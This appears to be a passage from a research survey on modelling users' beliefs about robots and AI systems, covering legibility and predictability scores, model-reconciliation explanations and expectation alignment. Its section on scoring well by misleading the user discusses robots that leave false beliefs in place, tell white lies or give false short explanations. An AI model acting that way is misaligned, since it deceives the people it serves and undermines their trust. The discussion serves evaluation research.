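It would still be risky to assume that every user thinks this way. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies robots that learn a goal by watching someone. A literal user just pursues the goal, while a pedagogic user acts to teach it. Suppose the robot is learning whether walking on the grass is allowed, and starts at 50%. If it is allowed, a literal user is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic user always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the user takes the pavement, a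 robot that assumes a literal user lowers the probability from 50% to one third. A robot that assumes a pedagogic user lowers it to zero, which is far too confident if the user wasn't trying to teach anything.

Milli and Dragan prove that overestimating the user in this way is never better than underestimating, in any task where user and robot share the same payoff. Each robot does as well as possible with the type of user it assumes, and a pedagogic user does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal user does. With the user written first and the robot second, it follows that:

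payoff(pedagogic, literal) ≥ payoff(literal, literal) ≥ payoff(literal, pedagogic)

In data from 60 people, the literal robot did at least as well even with those who were trying to teach. The proof is about a robot that infers a goal, but an evaluator who interprets a skipped song makes the same kind of inference. A sensible precaution is to compute the result twice, once assuming the user is trying to teach and once assuming they are not, and see whether it changes.

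### What existing research includes

Tulli and colleagues searched four major AI conferences for papers from 2020 to 2023 that model people in sequential decision-making. They found 312 and kept 46. The great majority of these model the person's knowledge, mostly M^H, and few model M_h^R. Fewer papers model the person's reasoning, and only a few model their vocabulary. Only a handful include user studies.

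Some of this imbalance arises because most of the papers treat the person as an end user, for whom M^H matters most. Someone who supervises or teaches a system relies mainly on M_h^R, and a teammate needs both. Tulli and colleagues expected there to be more work on supervisors and teammates at robotics conferences, which they didn't search.

Research on human–computer interaction has much more to offer on M_h^R. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews 88 studies that tried to find out how people understand AI systems. But the studies use different definitions of a mental model, and their methods depend more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on theory. This makes their results hard to compare and even harder to put into a formula.

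The table lists what a user model may need to contain. Sanchez and colleagues mention several of the methods in its last column, including teach-back, in which users explain the system in their own words. Few evaluations will need every row. Project Ernestine, for example, did not need to represent any of the user's beliefs about the system.

| Component | Question it answers | Evidence that could reveal it |
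|---|---|---|
| Preferences (in M^H) | What does the user want to happen? | Choices between outcomes, ratings, corrections |
| Own abilities (in M^H) | What can the user do with the result? | Watching the user attempt the task |
| View of the task (M_h^∗) | What does the user think is true and would work? | Interviews, thinking aloud |
| Model of the system (M_h^R), with degrees of confidence | What does the user think the system can do, knows and is trying to achieve? | Teach-back, drawings, stated confidence |
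| Expectation, computed from M_h^R and the user's reasoning | What does the user predict will happen? | Predictions made before the system acts |
| Reasoning | What does the user conclude from known facts? | Errors that remain once the user has the facts |
| Vocabulary | Do user and system mean the same thing by a word? | Card sorting, labels that both give to the same examples |
| Attention and effort | What does the user notice, and how much will they check? | Recall, time spent, screens opened |
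| Emotion | Do feelings change what the user chooses or notices? | Self-reports, choices under stress |
| Nested beliefs | What does the user think the system believes about them? | Changes in behaviour after learning what the system tracks |

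## Can surprise, clarity and predictability be computed from one model of the user's beliefs?

Sreedharan and colleagues' 2021 framework represents a user's uncertainty about a system as probabilities over different models of it. For example, an owner who is only 55% sure that a robot can use the kettle has at least two models of the robot in mind. The framework uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each model as the user watches the system act, and then computes three measures. Explicability is how well the behaviour fits some model the user already holds. Legibility is how strongly the behaviour reveals the system's true goal, or another true feature. Predictability is how well the user can foresee the rest of the behaviour.

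Researchers had already defined all three, but under incompatible assumptions about the user. For legibility, they assumed that the user considers several possible goals, one of which is correct. For explicability and predictability, they assumed that the user has a single model in mind, which had to be correct for predictability but not for explicability.

### Three scores from one set of beliefs

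The framework's running example is an office robot. Its manager thinks it is fetching either coffee or mail, but allows that this could be entirely wrong. The robot might be broken, or it might have a job the manager has never heard of. Sreedharan and colleagues represent this possibility with an extra hypothesis, M^0, under which every possible behaviour is equally likely, as if the robot moved at random. They assume that people normally start by giving M^0 a lower probability than their other models.

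Suppose the robot really is fetching coffee and heads straight for the coffee machine. With invented numbers, the manager's beliefs change like this:

| Model | Belief before | Probability of this route under the model | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.906 |
| Mail | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.060 |
| M^0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.034 |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.149. If τ is the behaviour so far and τ′ is the rest of it, the three scores are:

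Explicability = Σ P(M | τ), over every model except M^0

Legibility = Σ P(M | τ), over every model except M^0 that has the true feature

Predictability = Σ P(τ′ | τ, M) × P(M | τ), over every model including M^0

The direct route has an explicability of 0.906 + 0.060, or about 0.97. Its legibility is about 0.91, because only the coffee model has the right goal.

Predictability needs more information. Suppose a robot fetching coffee is equally likely to pass the next desk on the left or the right, a robot fetching mail would do neither, and M^0 gives each of 20 possible endings a probability of 0.05. The robot is about to go left. The predictability of that ending is 0.906 × 0.5 + 0.034 × 0.05, or about 0.45. The manager knows what the robot is doing and isn't surprised by it, but someone walking towards the same desk would still have to guess. (The published formula uses the belief before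 the robot moved, P(M), where Bayes' rule requires the updated belief. Taken literally, it would give 0.23, as if the manager had learned nothing by watching.)

Sreedharan and colleagues use these scores to choose behaviour. Their generalised human-aware planning problem consists of the robot's true model, the set of models the user considers, the user's initial beliefs, the probability of each behaviour under each model, and a cost function. The robot must find the lowest-cost behaviour it can carry out. For explicability, the cost is the sum of the probabilities of M^0 at each step, with a weight for each step. The weights matter because learning the robot's goal only when it reaches the coffee machine is of little use. An evaluator can apply the same formulas to behaviour produced by another method.

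### Why the user must be able to suspect a fault

Suppose the robot makes a strange detour that makes slightly more sense for coffee than for mail. Its probability is 0.002 under the coffee model, 0.00001 under the mail model and 0.05 under M^0. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.0009, 0.0000045 and 0.005, so legibility is only 0.0009 / 0.0059, or about 0.15, because most of the manager's belief has moved to M^0.

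Without M^0, the legibility of the same detour is about 0.995, because the detour is 200 times as likely for coffee as for mail and it no longer matters that it is very unlikely for either. The direct route scores only 0.94 without M^0, so an evaluator that considers only these two goals would rank the detour as the clearer behaviour, the reverse of the ranking with M^0.

Planning researchers have also run into this problem. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) use a closed list of goals and found that they needed an extra term to balance legibility against efficiency. That term penalizes detours because they take the robot more effort, whereas M^0 penalizes them because they confuse the user. These penalties can differ, since a route can require little effort from the robot and still confuse anyone watching.

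Legibility can never be higher than explicability in this framework, because it adds up some of the same probabilities. Behaviour that makes no sense to the user therefore can't be a clear signal of the robot's goal. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the framework, reports a test of this on people recruited online. One group saw a route on which the robot could no longer reach the mail, so its goal had to be coffee if those were the only two options. But the instructions said the robot might have other tasks, and the picture included a plant and a bin that the instructions didn't mention. Of the 30 people in this group, 27 answered that the robot was after neither coffee nor mail. In another group, which saw a direct route to the coffee, 28 of 31 guessed the goal correctly.

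This is good evidence against closed lists, at least when people have reason to think the list is incomplete. It is weaker evidence that M^0 describes what people think instead. Some participants may have decided that the robot was going to the bin, which is quite different from expecting it to move randomly. M^0 treats a manager who has formed a new theory the same as one who thinks the robot is broken, although the two managers would predict different next moves.

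### How the older definitions fit in

To recover the older definitions of explicability, we give the user one explicit model, M_h^R, plus M^0, and judge the whole behaviour at the end. Let p be the user's initial belief in M_h^R, L the probability of the behaviour under it, and ε the probability under M^0:

Explicability = pL / (pL + (1 − p)ε)

Since ε is the same for every behaviour, this score ranks behaviours in the same order as L does. If the user expects the robot to choose perfectly, L is zero for all but the best plans, so a plan is either explicable or not, as in some earlier work. If the user expects noisily rational choice, L falls as plans get worse than the best one, which matches definitions based on distance from the expected plan. Setting β to zero makes every plan equally likely and turns the model into M^0.

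The older definition of legibility follows if we remove M^0, let the models differ only in their goals, and include the true goal among them. Dragan and colleagues introduced it in 2013 for moving robot arms. As *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents it, the score is a weighted average over the whole movement, from time 0 to T:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

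The weight f(t) is larger at the start. When an arm reaches for one of two objects close together, a straight path is efficient but ambiguous, while a path that curves away from the other object early on is longer but more legible.

For predictability, we remove M^0 and leave the user with only the true model. This matches Fisac and colleagues' definition, but in the robot-arm research the most predictable path is the most efficient one to a known goal, which is closer to what Sreedharan and colleagues call explicable. Asking an observer to guess the whole rest of a plan also makes less sense when actions have random results. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) therefore scores how well an observer could guess each next action or state.

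Measures computed in one framework can still disagree. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, had already pointed out that an explicable plan can be unpredictable, and vice versa. In the office example, a route that is efficient whether the goal is coffee or mail is explicable but doesn't reveal the goal. A roundabout route that is equally inefficient for both goals, and leaves only one way to continue, is predictable but neither explicable nor legible.

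Unlike the distance-based version, the probabilistic version also predicts that how surprising a plan is depends on the alternatives the robot passed up. With β = 1, if the robot's plan costs 3 more than the best plan and those are the only two, its probability is 4.7%. If we add five plans that each cost 1 more than the best, that probability falls to 1.7%, although the robot's plan is no further from the best one than before.

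The 2020 version tested this with two nearly identical maps, one of which allowed more routes. On a scale from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising), 22 people gave the robot's route an average of 8.2 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and the analysis left out 12 other people who hadn't described the expected route correctly. The framework also predicts that behaviour should be about equally unsurprising whether one or two models account for it. Groups of 31 and 32 people gave average ratings of 1.9 and 2.2 on a seven-point scale, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.4), but groups this small provide little evidence for the prediction.

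### Explanations as changes to the user's model

A robot that would otherwise surprise its user can either behave differently or change what the user believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, formalised the second option. A plan needs an explanation if it is the cheapest plan in the robot's model but not in the user's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model, all of them true in the robot's model. A complete explanation makes the plan the cheapest in the user's corrected model too. In symbols, with π for the plan and E for the corrections, the shortest complete explanation solves this problem:

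Minimise the size of E, so that cost(π, M_h^R + E) = lowest cost of any plan in M_h^R + E

We can apply this to the version of the tea robot that can use a microwave. The owner sees it pour cold water over a tea bag. Sreedharan suggests that the robot could explain that it can't use a kettle or dip a tea bag. With invented costs, the owner has three plans in mind:

| Plan | Cost in the owner's model | Can the robot do it? |
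|---|---|---|
| Boil the kettle and pour | 3 | No |
| Microwave the water, then dip the tea bag | 4 | No |
| Microwave the cup with the tea bag in it | 5 | Yes |

The shortest complete explanation corrects the owner's beliefs about both the kettle and dipping. If the robot only mentions the kettle, the owner will wonder why it doesn't heat the water first and dip the tea bag afterwards. If it only mentions dipping, the kettle still looks better. The explanation leaves out the top shelf because the owner's mistake about it has nothing to do with the cold water. If the owner expects noisily rational choice with β = 1, they give the robot's actual plan a probability of 9% before the explanation, 27% after hearing about the kettle, and 100% after both corrections.

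The shortest explanation can fail when the user later learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The robot can explain why it tucks in its arm by saying only that moving requires it. But if the user then learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate crouching action, and the plan will look wrong again. A longer explanation, that tucking in the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso, remains valid whatever else the user learns about the robot.

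Finding a short explanation may require a lot of computing, because each additional difference between the models doubles the number of possible sets of corrections. In a toy problem about stacking blocks, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. The explanations it found in the harder case were short, with two or three corrections out of a possible ten.

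A follow-up of the same name, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), tested such explanations on 27 people. Each played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot in a damaged building and had a map that might be out of date. For each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route, and the participant decided whether it was the best one or merely workable. Participants could first ask for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to the map. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested.

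Most people who asked for an explanation went on to judge the route correctly. Every participant could ask, though, so there is no comparison group to show how much the explanations helped. The study is more informative about their price:

| Type of route | Average cost to the robot | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the commander's map | 16 | 0 |

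An evaluator who scored only surprise would favour the last type, although it cost the robot about three times as much as the first. Even with that type, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time, though the route was the best on their own map. The researchers attributed this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route. The formal definition accounts for neither, because it assumes that users can work out the best plan as well as the robot.

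In a companion study, 22 other people took the robot's role and explained its routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. They mostly marked every difference unless they were told to be brief, in which case they mostly found the shortest complete explanation. So people can produce the explanations the theory recommends, but they don't seem to do it spontaneously, at least when listing every difference is easy.

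The definition also has a gap, because it only requires corrections to be true in the robot's model, M^R, which may itself be wrong. A robot may refuse to open a drawer because it wrongly believes the drawer is already open. If the user accepts this explanation, the two models agree but are both wrong. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) therefore let the user of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm correct the robot. They also consider it unrealistic for such a robot to know the user's whole model, so their system uses a language model to compare the user's question with the robot's lists of objects and actions and find the probable misunderstanding. This only works for behaviour that the user asks about.

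### Scoring well by misleading the user

Suppose the office robot's real job is to empty a bin next to the coffee machine, a task the manager has never considered. The robot takes the same direct route as before, and its explicability is still 0.97, even though the manager is now 91% sure of something false. Explicability measures only whether the user has some explanation for the behaviour, so a robot can score well for leaving a user's mistake in place, or even for reinforcing it.

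Sreedharan and colleagues say that one could call such behaviour a white lie if it only serves to make the interaction easier. In a milder version, the robot considers only the plans that are best in its own model and picks the one that best fits the user's expectations. They describe this as lying by omission, because the robot still does not correct the user's false beliefs.

The framework includes a deception score, −P(M^R | τ), which is highest when the user assigns zero probability to the robot's true model. A separate obfuscation score uses entropy, which measures how evenly the user's beliefs are spread over the models. An evaluator who knows what the robot is really doing can therefore see that the bin-emptying robot scores 0.97 on explicability and zero on legibility. The manager can't see this, and neither can an evaluator who only asks managers whether they were surprised.

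The deception score also has a weakness, because it measures how wrong the user ends up rather than how much the robot contributed. The manager already gave the bin zero probability before the robot moved, so the robot would get the worst possible score for any route. Comparing the user's beliefs before and after the robot moves would be fairer, but it would miss a robot that keeps quiet about a user's mistake it could easily correct.

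Explanations raise the same problem, because a false explanation can be shorter than a true one. The tea robot needs two true corrections to justify the cold water, but it could justify it with one false claim, that water is only safe to heat with the tea bag already in it. The 2017 definition rules this out by requiring corrections to be true in the robot's model, and the paper warns that a planner without this rule could deceive people. An evaluator who rewards short explanations also has to check that the corrections are true in the robot's model.

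People disagree about whether such lies are acceptable. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people online about a search-and-rescue team. In one scenario, a team member could explain a roundabout route truthfully, by listing every blocked passage, or falsely, by saying that one unblocked door was blocked. Across this and similar scenarios, opinions split for and against, with few people in the middle. It made little difference whether a person or a robot misled a human teammate, but people minded less when the misled teammate was a robot. The results suggest that an evaluator can't rely on a shared view of how heavily to penalise a white lie, though the scenarios were imaginary and people might react differently after discovering that a real robot had misled them.

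### Who supplies the numbers?

All of these scores depend on the user's initial beliefs and on the probability of each behaviour under each model. The prior for M^0 matters especially. This table repeats the office calculation with different priors, dividing the rest equally between coffee and mail:

| Prior for M^0 | Legibility of the direct route | Legibility of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.995 |
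| 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.15 |

The detour is the clearer signal if the manager starts out thinking there is a 0.1% chance that something is wrong, but the direct route is clearer if the manager starts at 1%. Few managers could say which number is closer to their own suspicion. The direct route's scores barely change between the two, so the framework is much more reliable for ordinary behaviour than for strange behaviour, where an evaluator most needs M^0.

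Researchers have often supplied the other numbers by hand. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes several methods for legible robot motion and notes that all of them use a hand-crafted model of the observer. This may be good enough for the movement of a robot arm. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues argued in their 2018 taxonomy that it is reasonable to assume people expect short paths, but that their expectations about whole tasks vary much more. They also doubted that a model learned from a crowd would suit a particular person. Estimating an individual's beliefs is a separate problem, and so is finding out what that person wants.

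The formulas also cover only a single encounter. For legibility and predictability, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest carrying the user's updated beliefs over to the next encounter. This works less well for explicability. A manager who has seen the same detour every morning for a week has probably thought of a reason for it and is no longer surprised. M^0 can represent the failure of the manager's old models on the first morning, but the framework has no rule for inferring what the manager came to believe instead.

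## Can the same model say whether the system did what the user wanted?

The scores for the office robot measure how well its manager understands it, but not whether the manager wanted coffee. To judge that, an evaluator needs a statement of what the user wants, which in most research is a reward function. Researchers usually assume that the user has one true reward function and that the written version is an imperfect copy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, starts from a true reward too complex to write out exactly.

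*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) drops the idea of a true reward. In its framework, a user wants certain things to happen and writes a reward that they think will make the system bring them about. The reward can be wrong because the user is wrong about the system, so judging the reward requires a model of the user's beliefs.

### From wishes to a reward

Their main example is a robot with two switches in front of it. One switch takes it to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants the robot to end up safe, but has confused the switches. Let's say the supervisor thinks the left one is safe, when it's really the right one. The framework describes the situation in six steps:

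| Term | Meaning | With the switches |
|---|---|---|
| User's domain | The user's model of the system (M_h^R) without its rewards | Left leads to safety |
| System's domain | The system's own model without its rewards | Right leads to safety |
| Expectation set | Conditions on how often the system visits certain states | Reach the safe state, never enter the unsafe one |
| Sufficient reward | In the user's domain, every policy the user thinks the system might choose meets all the conditions | One point for pressing left |
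| Misspecified reward | A sufficient reward for which some optimal policy in the system's domain breaks a condition | The robot presses left and ends up unsafe |
| Expectation-aligned policy | A policy that meets all the conditions in the system's domain | Press right |

Each condition compares visits to a set of states with a number. "Never enter the unsafe state" becomes "visits = 0", and "reach the safe state" becomes "visits > 0". Later visits count less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a robot that presses a switch and then stays in the safe state forever makes 1 visit to the start and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted visits to the safe state. Multiplying by 1 − 0.9 turns these counts into shares of the robot's discounted time, 0.1 and 0.9, so a condition could also require the robot to spend at least half that time near its charger.

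Despite its name, an expectation set lists what the user wants, not what the user predicts. But the user's predictions affect which of these wants they write into the reward. If an owner doesn't want a robot on the table but thinks it can't jump, they have no reason to penalise jumping onto the table. Asking users for a list of conditions instead of a reward wouldn't solve this, because they would leave out the same things.

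Instructions in ordinary language have a similar gap. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a lossy version of the user's intent that leaves out the requirements the user took for granted and the alternatives the user silently rejected.

### Can one reward serve both models?

Mechergui and Sreedharan state a theorem that seems to rule out a single true reward. For some tasks, any reward that is sufficient in the user's domain is misspecified in the system's domain. Their proof uses the switches, where a reward that satisfies the supervisor has to make pressing left the best choice in the supervisor's domain. The robot will then press left too and end up in the unsafe state.

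This works if the reward is for pressing a switch. But the paper defines a reward as a number for taking an action in a state, so the supervisor can also reward actions taken in the safe end state. Suppose the robot gets one point for every step it spends there and nothing otherwise. The supervisor expects the robot to press left. The robot knows what the switches do, so it presses right and ends up safe. The same reward works in both domains, so the example doesn't prove the theorem.

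The robot must be able to act in an end state and can therefore earn reward there. The paper counts visits to a state by adding up the actions taken in it, so a state without actions would always have zero visits. No policy could then meet the condition of reaching safety, even in the supervisor's domain. Mechergui and Sreedharan also attach rewards to states in their experiments.

The theorem is still true, because a different example proves it. Suppose a cleaning robot can enter either the kitchen or the hall from its charging station. If it enters the higher room, it spends one time step there and then drops into the other room. It can't climb, so once it is in the lower room, it stays there. The owner wants it to clean both rooms and thinks the kitchen is higher, but the hall is.

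| Room the robot enters | What happens in the owner's domain | What happens in the robot's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Kitchen, hall, hall, hall… | Kitchen, kitchen, kitchen, kitchen… |
| Hall | Hall, hall, hall, hall… | Hall, kitchen, kitchen, kitchen… |

In the owner's domain, the robot has to enter the kitchen to clean both rooms. The two sequences in that column differ only in the first room, so the reward has to be higher for starting in the kitchen than in the hall. In the robot's domain, the sequences again differ only in the first room, but the reward has to be higher for starting in the hall, so no single reward can meet both requirements.

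Even this example depends on the reward having no memory. If the state also recorded which rooms the robot has cleaned, the owner could reward the robot for having cleaned both, and that reward would work in both domains. So the theorem holds for rewards that depend only on the current state and action, but it's a weak argument against the general idea that users have a true objective.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already proved a similar result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In their example, the task is to take a specified action in each of two states, and rewards depend only on the state. One action keeps the agent where it is, and the other moves it to the other state. A second environment swaps these effects. The required actions make the agent settle in one state in the first environment and in the other state in the second, so no state-based reward works in both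 environments. Rewarding the actions directly would solve the problem here.

In all three examples, the user cares about one thing and rewards another. The supervisor cares about safety but rewards pressing a switch. The owner wants two clean rooms but can base the reward only on the room the robot is in. In Abel and colleagues' example, the user cares about actions but can reward only states. Users who reward the outcome can be wrong about the method without doing much harm, but Mechergui and Sreedharan, citing earlier research, note that people often write their idea of the method into the reward.

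### Working out what the user meant

Even a bad reward is evidence of what the user wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, show how a robot can use this evidence. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. The robot assumes that Alice chose her reward by noisily rational choice, with a particular environment in mind:

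P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment)

The environment Alice imagined had no lava. She would have been just as likely to write this reward if she considered lava terrible as if she didn't mind it, so the robot stays unsure about lava and plans cautiously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut across the lava is worth 8 if lava is harmless and −100 if it isn't, while the way round is worth 6. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because 6 is better than −100.

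Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that their theorem rules out this method, because the method searches for one reward that fits both the imagined and the actual environment. The switches example doesn't support their argument, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attach rewards to states. The two-room example does, but only if the state doesn't record what the robot has already cleaned.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's own method infers conditions instead of a reward. It handles only goal states, which the robot must visit, and forbidden states, which it must never enter. It also assumes that the user thinks the robot might choose any optimal policy. Suppose a robot has to carry tea from the kitchen to its owner's chair, and the owner thinks the quickest route is through the hall. The robot proceeds like this:

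1. It works out which policies are optimal in the owner's domain. All of them go through the hall and none through the living room.
2. It treats states that all these policies visit as possible goals (the hall and the chair) and states that none of them visit as possibly forbidden (the living room). A state that only some of them visit can't be either, because the owner would then have rejected the reward.
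3. It looks for a policy in its own domain that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If there is one, it follows that policy without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, it asks about states that stand in the way. If someone has locked the hall door, it may ask whether it has to go through the hall and whether it has to avoid the living room. It then updates its lists and tries again.

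Steps 3 and 4 rely on a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Let x(s) be the discounted number of visits to state s, and d(s) the amount by which a policy misses the condition on that state. The robot solves this problem:

Minimise Σ d(s), with every d(s) ≥ 0, so that

- x(s) = d(s) for every possibly forbidden state
- x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε for every possible goal
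- x(s) = start(s) + γ × Σ x(s′, a′) × T^R(s′, a′, s) for every state

The last line ensures that the robot can produce these visits. Visits to a state must equal the discounted visits that arrive from other states under the robot's own transition function T^R, plus 1 if the robot starts there. If the d(s) sum to zero, the robot has found a suitable policy. If not, the states with a positive d(s) are the ones to ask about.

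The small positive number ε corrects a zero in the published program. Visits can't be negative, so with a zero there, every policy would satisfy the goal conditions, including one that never leaves the kitchen. The program also ignores the owner's reward once it has the two lists. A robot that brings the tea tomorrow, or has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving, meets the condition "visits > 0" just as well as one that comes straight away. The framework allows stricter conditions, but this algorithm doesn't use them.

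### What the experiments tested

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world, which are simple maps made of squares. The robot had to reach a goal and avoid certain squares, and the simulated user had a slightly wrong idea of the map. In one domain, for instance, the user didn't know about a moving walkway. Depending on the domain and the size of the grid, the robot asked an average of about 1.4 to 14 questions. These are the results for the largest grid in each domain:

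| Domain | Grid | Questions asked | Seconds | Conditions broken by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Fourteen questions is far fewer than the grid's 121 squares, but it is still a lot for a user who only wants a robot to cross a room.

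The poor results in the last column come from an altered version of inverse reward design. The researchers removed the inference about possible true rewards, which gives the method its name, and instead gave the robot a positive reward for every possible goal and a negative one for every possibly forbidden state. This version also couldn't ask questions. The comparison shows that guessing is worse than asking someone who always answers correctly, but it is weak evidence of how the original method would have done.

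A second baseline, from Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. Its robot changes something in its environment only if it knows the user doesn't mind. They designed the method mainly to find one good question about a few features of the environment, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of relevant features. Mechergui and Sreedharan ran it with every feature unknown, so its failure isn't very surprising.

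No people took part in the experiments. The program had exact information about how the user's map was wrong, and it got its answers by looking up the true conditions. Mechergui and Sreedharan say their method is guaranteed never to break a condition, but the guarantee depends on both of these advantages and on the user having thought of every optimal policy. Suppose the routes through the hall and the living room are equally short, and the owner has just washed the living room carpet but thought only of the route through the hall. The robot will conclude that the living room can't be forbidden, because some optimal policies go through it. It may then cross the wet carpet without asking.

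An appendix adapts the method to noisily rational users. The robot then considers every policy the user might plausibly have had in mind, so the lists of possible goals and forbidden states get longer, and the robot will probably have to ask more questions. The experiments didn't include this version. Real users' answers would also depend on what they believe the robot is doing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents such beliefs as a probability distribution over the robot's possible behaviours.

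*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the robot knows the user's domain, giving it a set of domains the user might believe in. In each domain, the robot looks for bottlenecks, states that every route to the goal passes through. The user has no reason to mention these, because they seem unavoidable. The robot asks about the bottlenecks that might matter only when it can't visit them all. On 8 × 8 grids in three of the four test domains, it needed an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for asking about every candidate.

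The answers again came from a program with access to the truth, and Tulli and colleagues name user studies as an immediate next step. They also point out that the set can always include every possible domain. But every state is a bottleneck in some possible domain, so a robot with no information about the user's beliefs would have to treat every state as a candidate. The method therefore still needs a fairly good user model to limit the number of questions.

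### Starting from a plan instead of a reward

Users can also show what they want by suggesting how to do it. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Goal Alignment* (2023), the user gives the robot an incomplete goal and a plan they think would work. In the example, again a tea-making robot, the user asks for tea and tells the robot to fetch a ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good tea leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, and if it considered only the stated goal, it would use the cheap leaves within reach.

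The robot can still simulate the plan in the user's model and see what would be true at the end. If the plan would achieve what the user wants there, then:

stated goal ⊆ true goal ⊆ everything true at the end of the plan in the user's model

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". In this case, the true goal includes tea, and may also include the good leaves, the position of the ladder and the fact that the robot used it. The robot ranks these facts by how well they explain the length of the plan:

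P(fact is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |cost of the user's plan − cost of the cheapest plan that also achieves the fact|)

The user's plan has five steps. Suppose that making tea with the cheap leaves would take two. If the user wants the good leaves, the shortest plan in the user's model also has five steps, so the fact that the tea uses good leaves gets a weight of exp(0) = 1. The two-step plan would also produce tea that contains water, so with β = 1 that fact gets a weight of only exp(−3) ≈ 0.05. Using the ladder explains the plan's length as well as using the good leaves does, so the robot has to ask whether the ladder matters. In this example, it asked an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible 8.

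In 13 of 25 standard planning problems, the robot didn't have to ask anything, because it could achieve everything the user's plan would have achieved. But in problems about stacking blocks, it asked almost every possible question. As in the later work, the program had the user's model and always got correct answers.

The 2023 method considers only the final state of a task in which each action always has the same result. Expectation sets also cover what happens along the way and allow for results that vary by chance. But a plan can contain information that a reward lacks, such as the detour to the good leaves. Both methods avoid asking the user questions by doing more than the user may have wanted. A robot that can move a ladder but not climb it might pointlessly put it next to the cupboard, because the ladder would have stood there at the end of the user's plan.

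### When users want too little, or the wrong thing

A system can meet all of a user's conditions because the user expects little of it. An owner who thinks their robot can't use a kettle may ask for tea and accept whatever it brings. The robot then meets all the owner's conditions even if it can use the kettle but serves cold tea anyway.

Under these definitions, a reward is sufficient only if the user thinks it will make the system meet every condition in the expectation set. If the set included hot tea, which the robot's owner considers impossible, no reward would be sufficient. The set therefore contains only wishes that the user believes the system can fulfil. A company could improve its evaluation results by persuading customers that its robot can do very little.

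A ranking would handle this case better than a list of conditions, because the owner can prefer hot tea to cold without believing that hot tea is possible. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* (Muslimani et al., 2024) proposes a score for how similarly a person and a reward function rank different behaviours. This gives an evaluator a graded result instead of a pass or fail, but someone has to show the person behaviours they hadn't thought of.

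Avoiding questions can also keep users' expectations low. Tulli and colleagues describe a tourist who asks for a way to the art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. If that route is open, the robot can satisfy every possible wish by suggesting it, so it has no reason to ask whether the river matters. The tourist walks and never hears about the metro. The method favours shorter routes, but only when this requires no extra questions. Tulli and colleagues suggest testing whether people would accept more questions for a much more efficient result. Sreedharan's rule of pointing out overlooked opportunities would help the tourist but add one more interruption.

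Other conditions rest on a false belief. Suppose someone with a cold wants a chatbot's help getting antibiotics, which don't work against cold viruses. If getting antibiotics is one of their conditions, a chatbot that talks them out of it fails the test. Mechergui and Sreedharan say that conditions carry over directly from the user's domain to the system's. That is true of "get well soon", but the person would probably drop "get antibiotics" after learning that antibiotics won't help.

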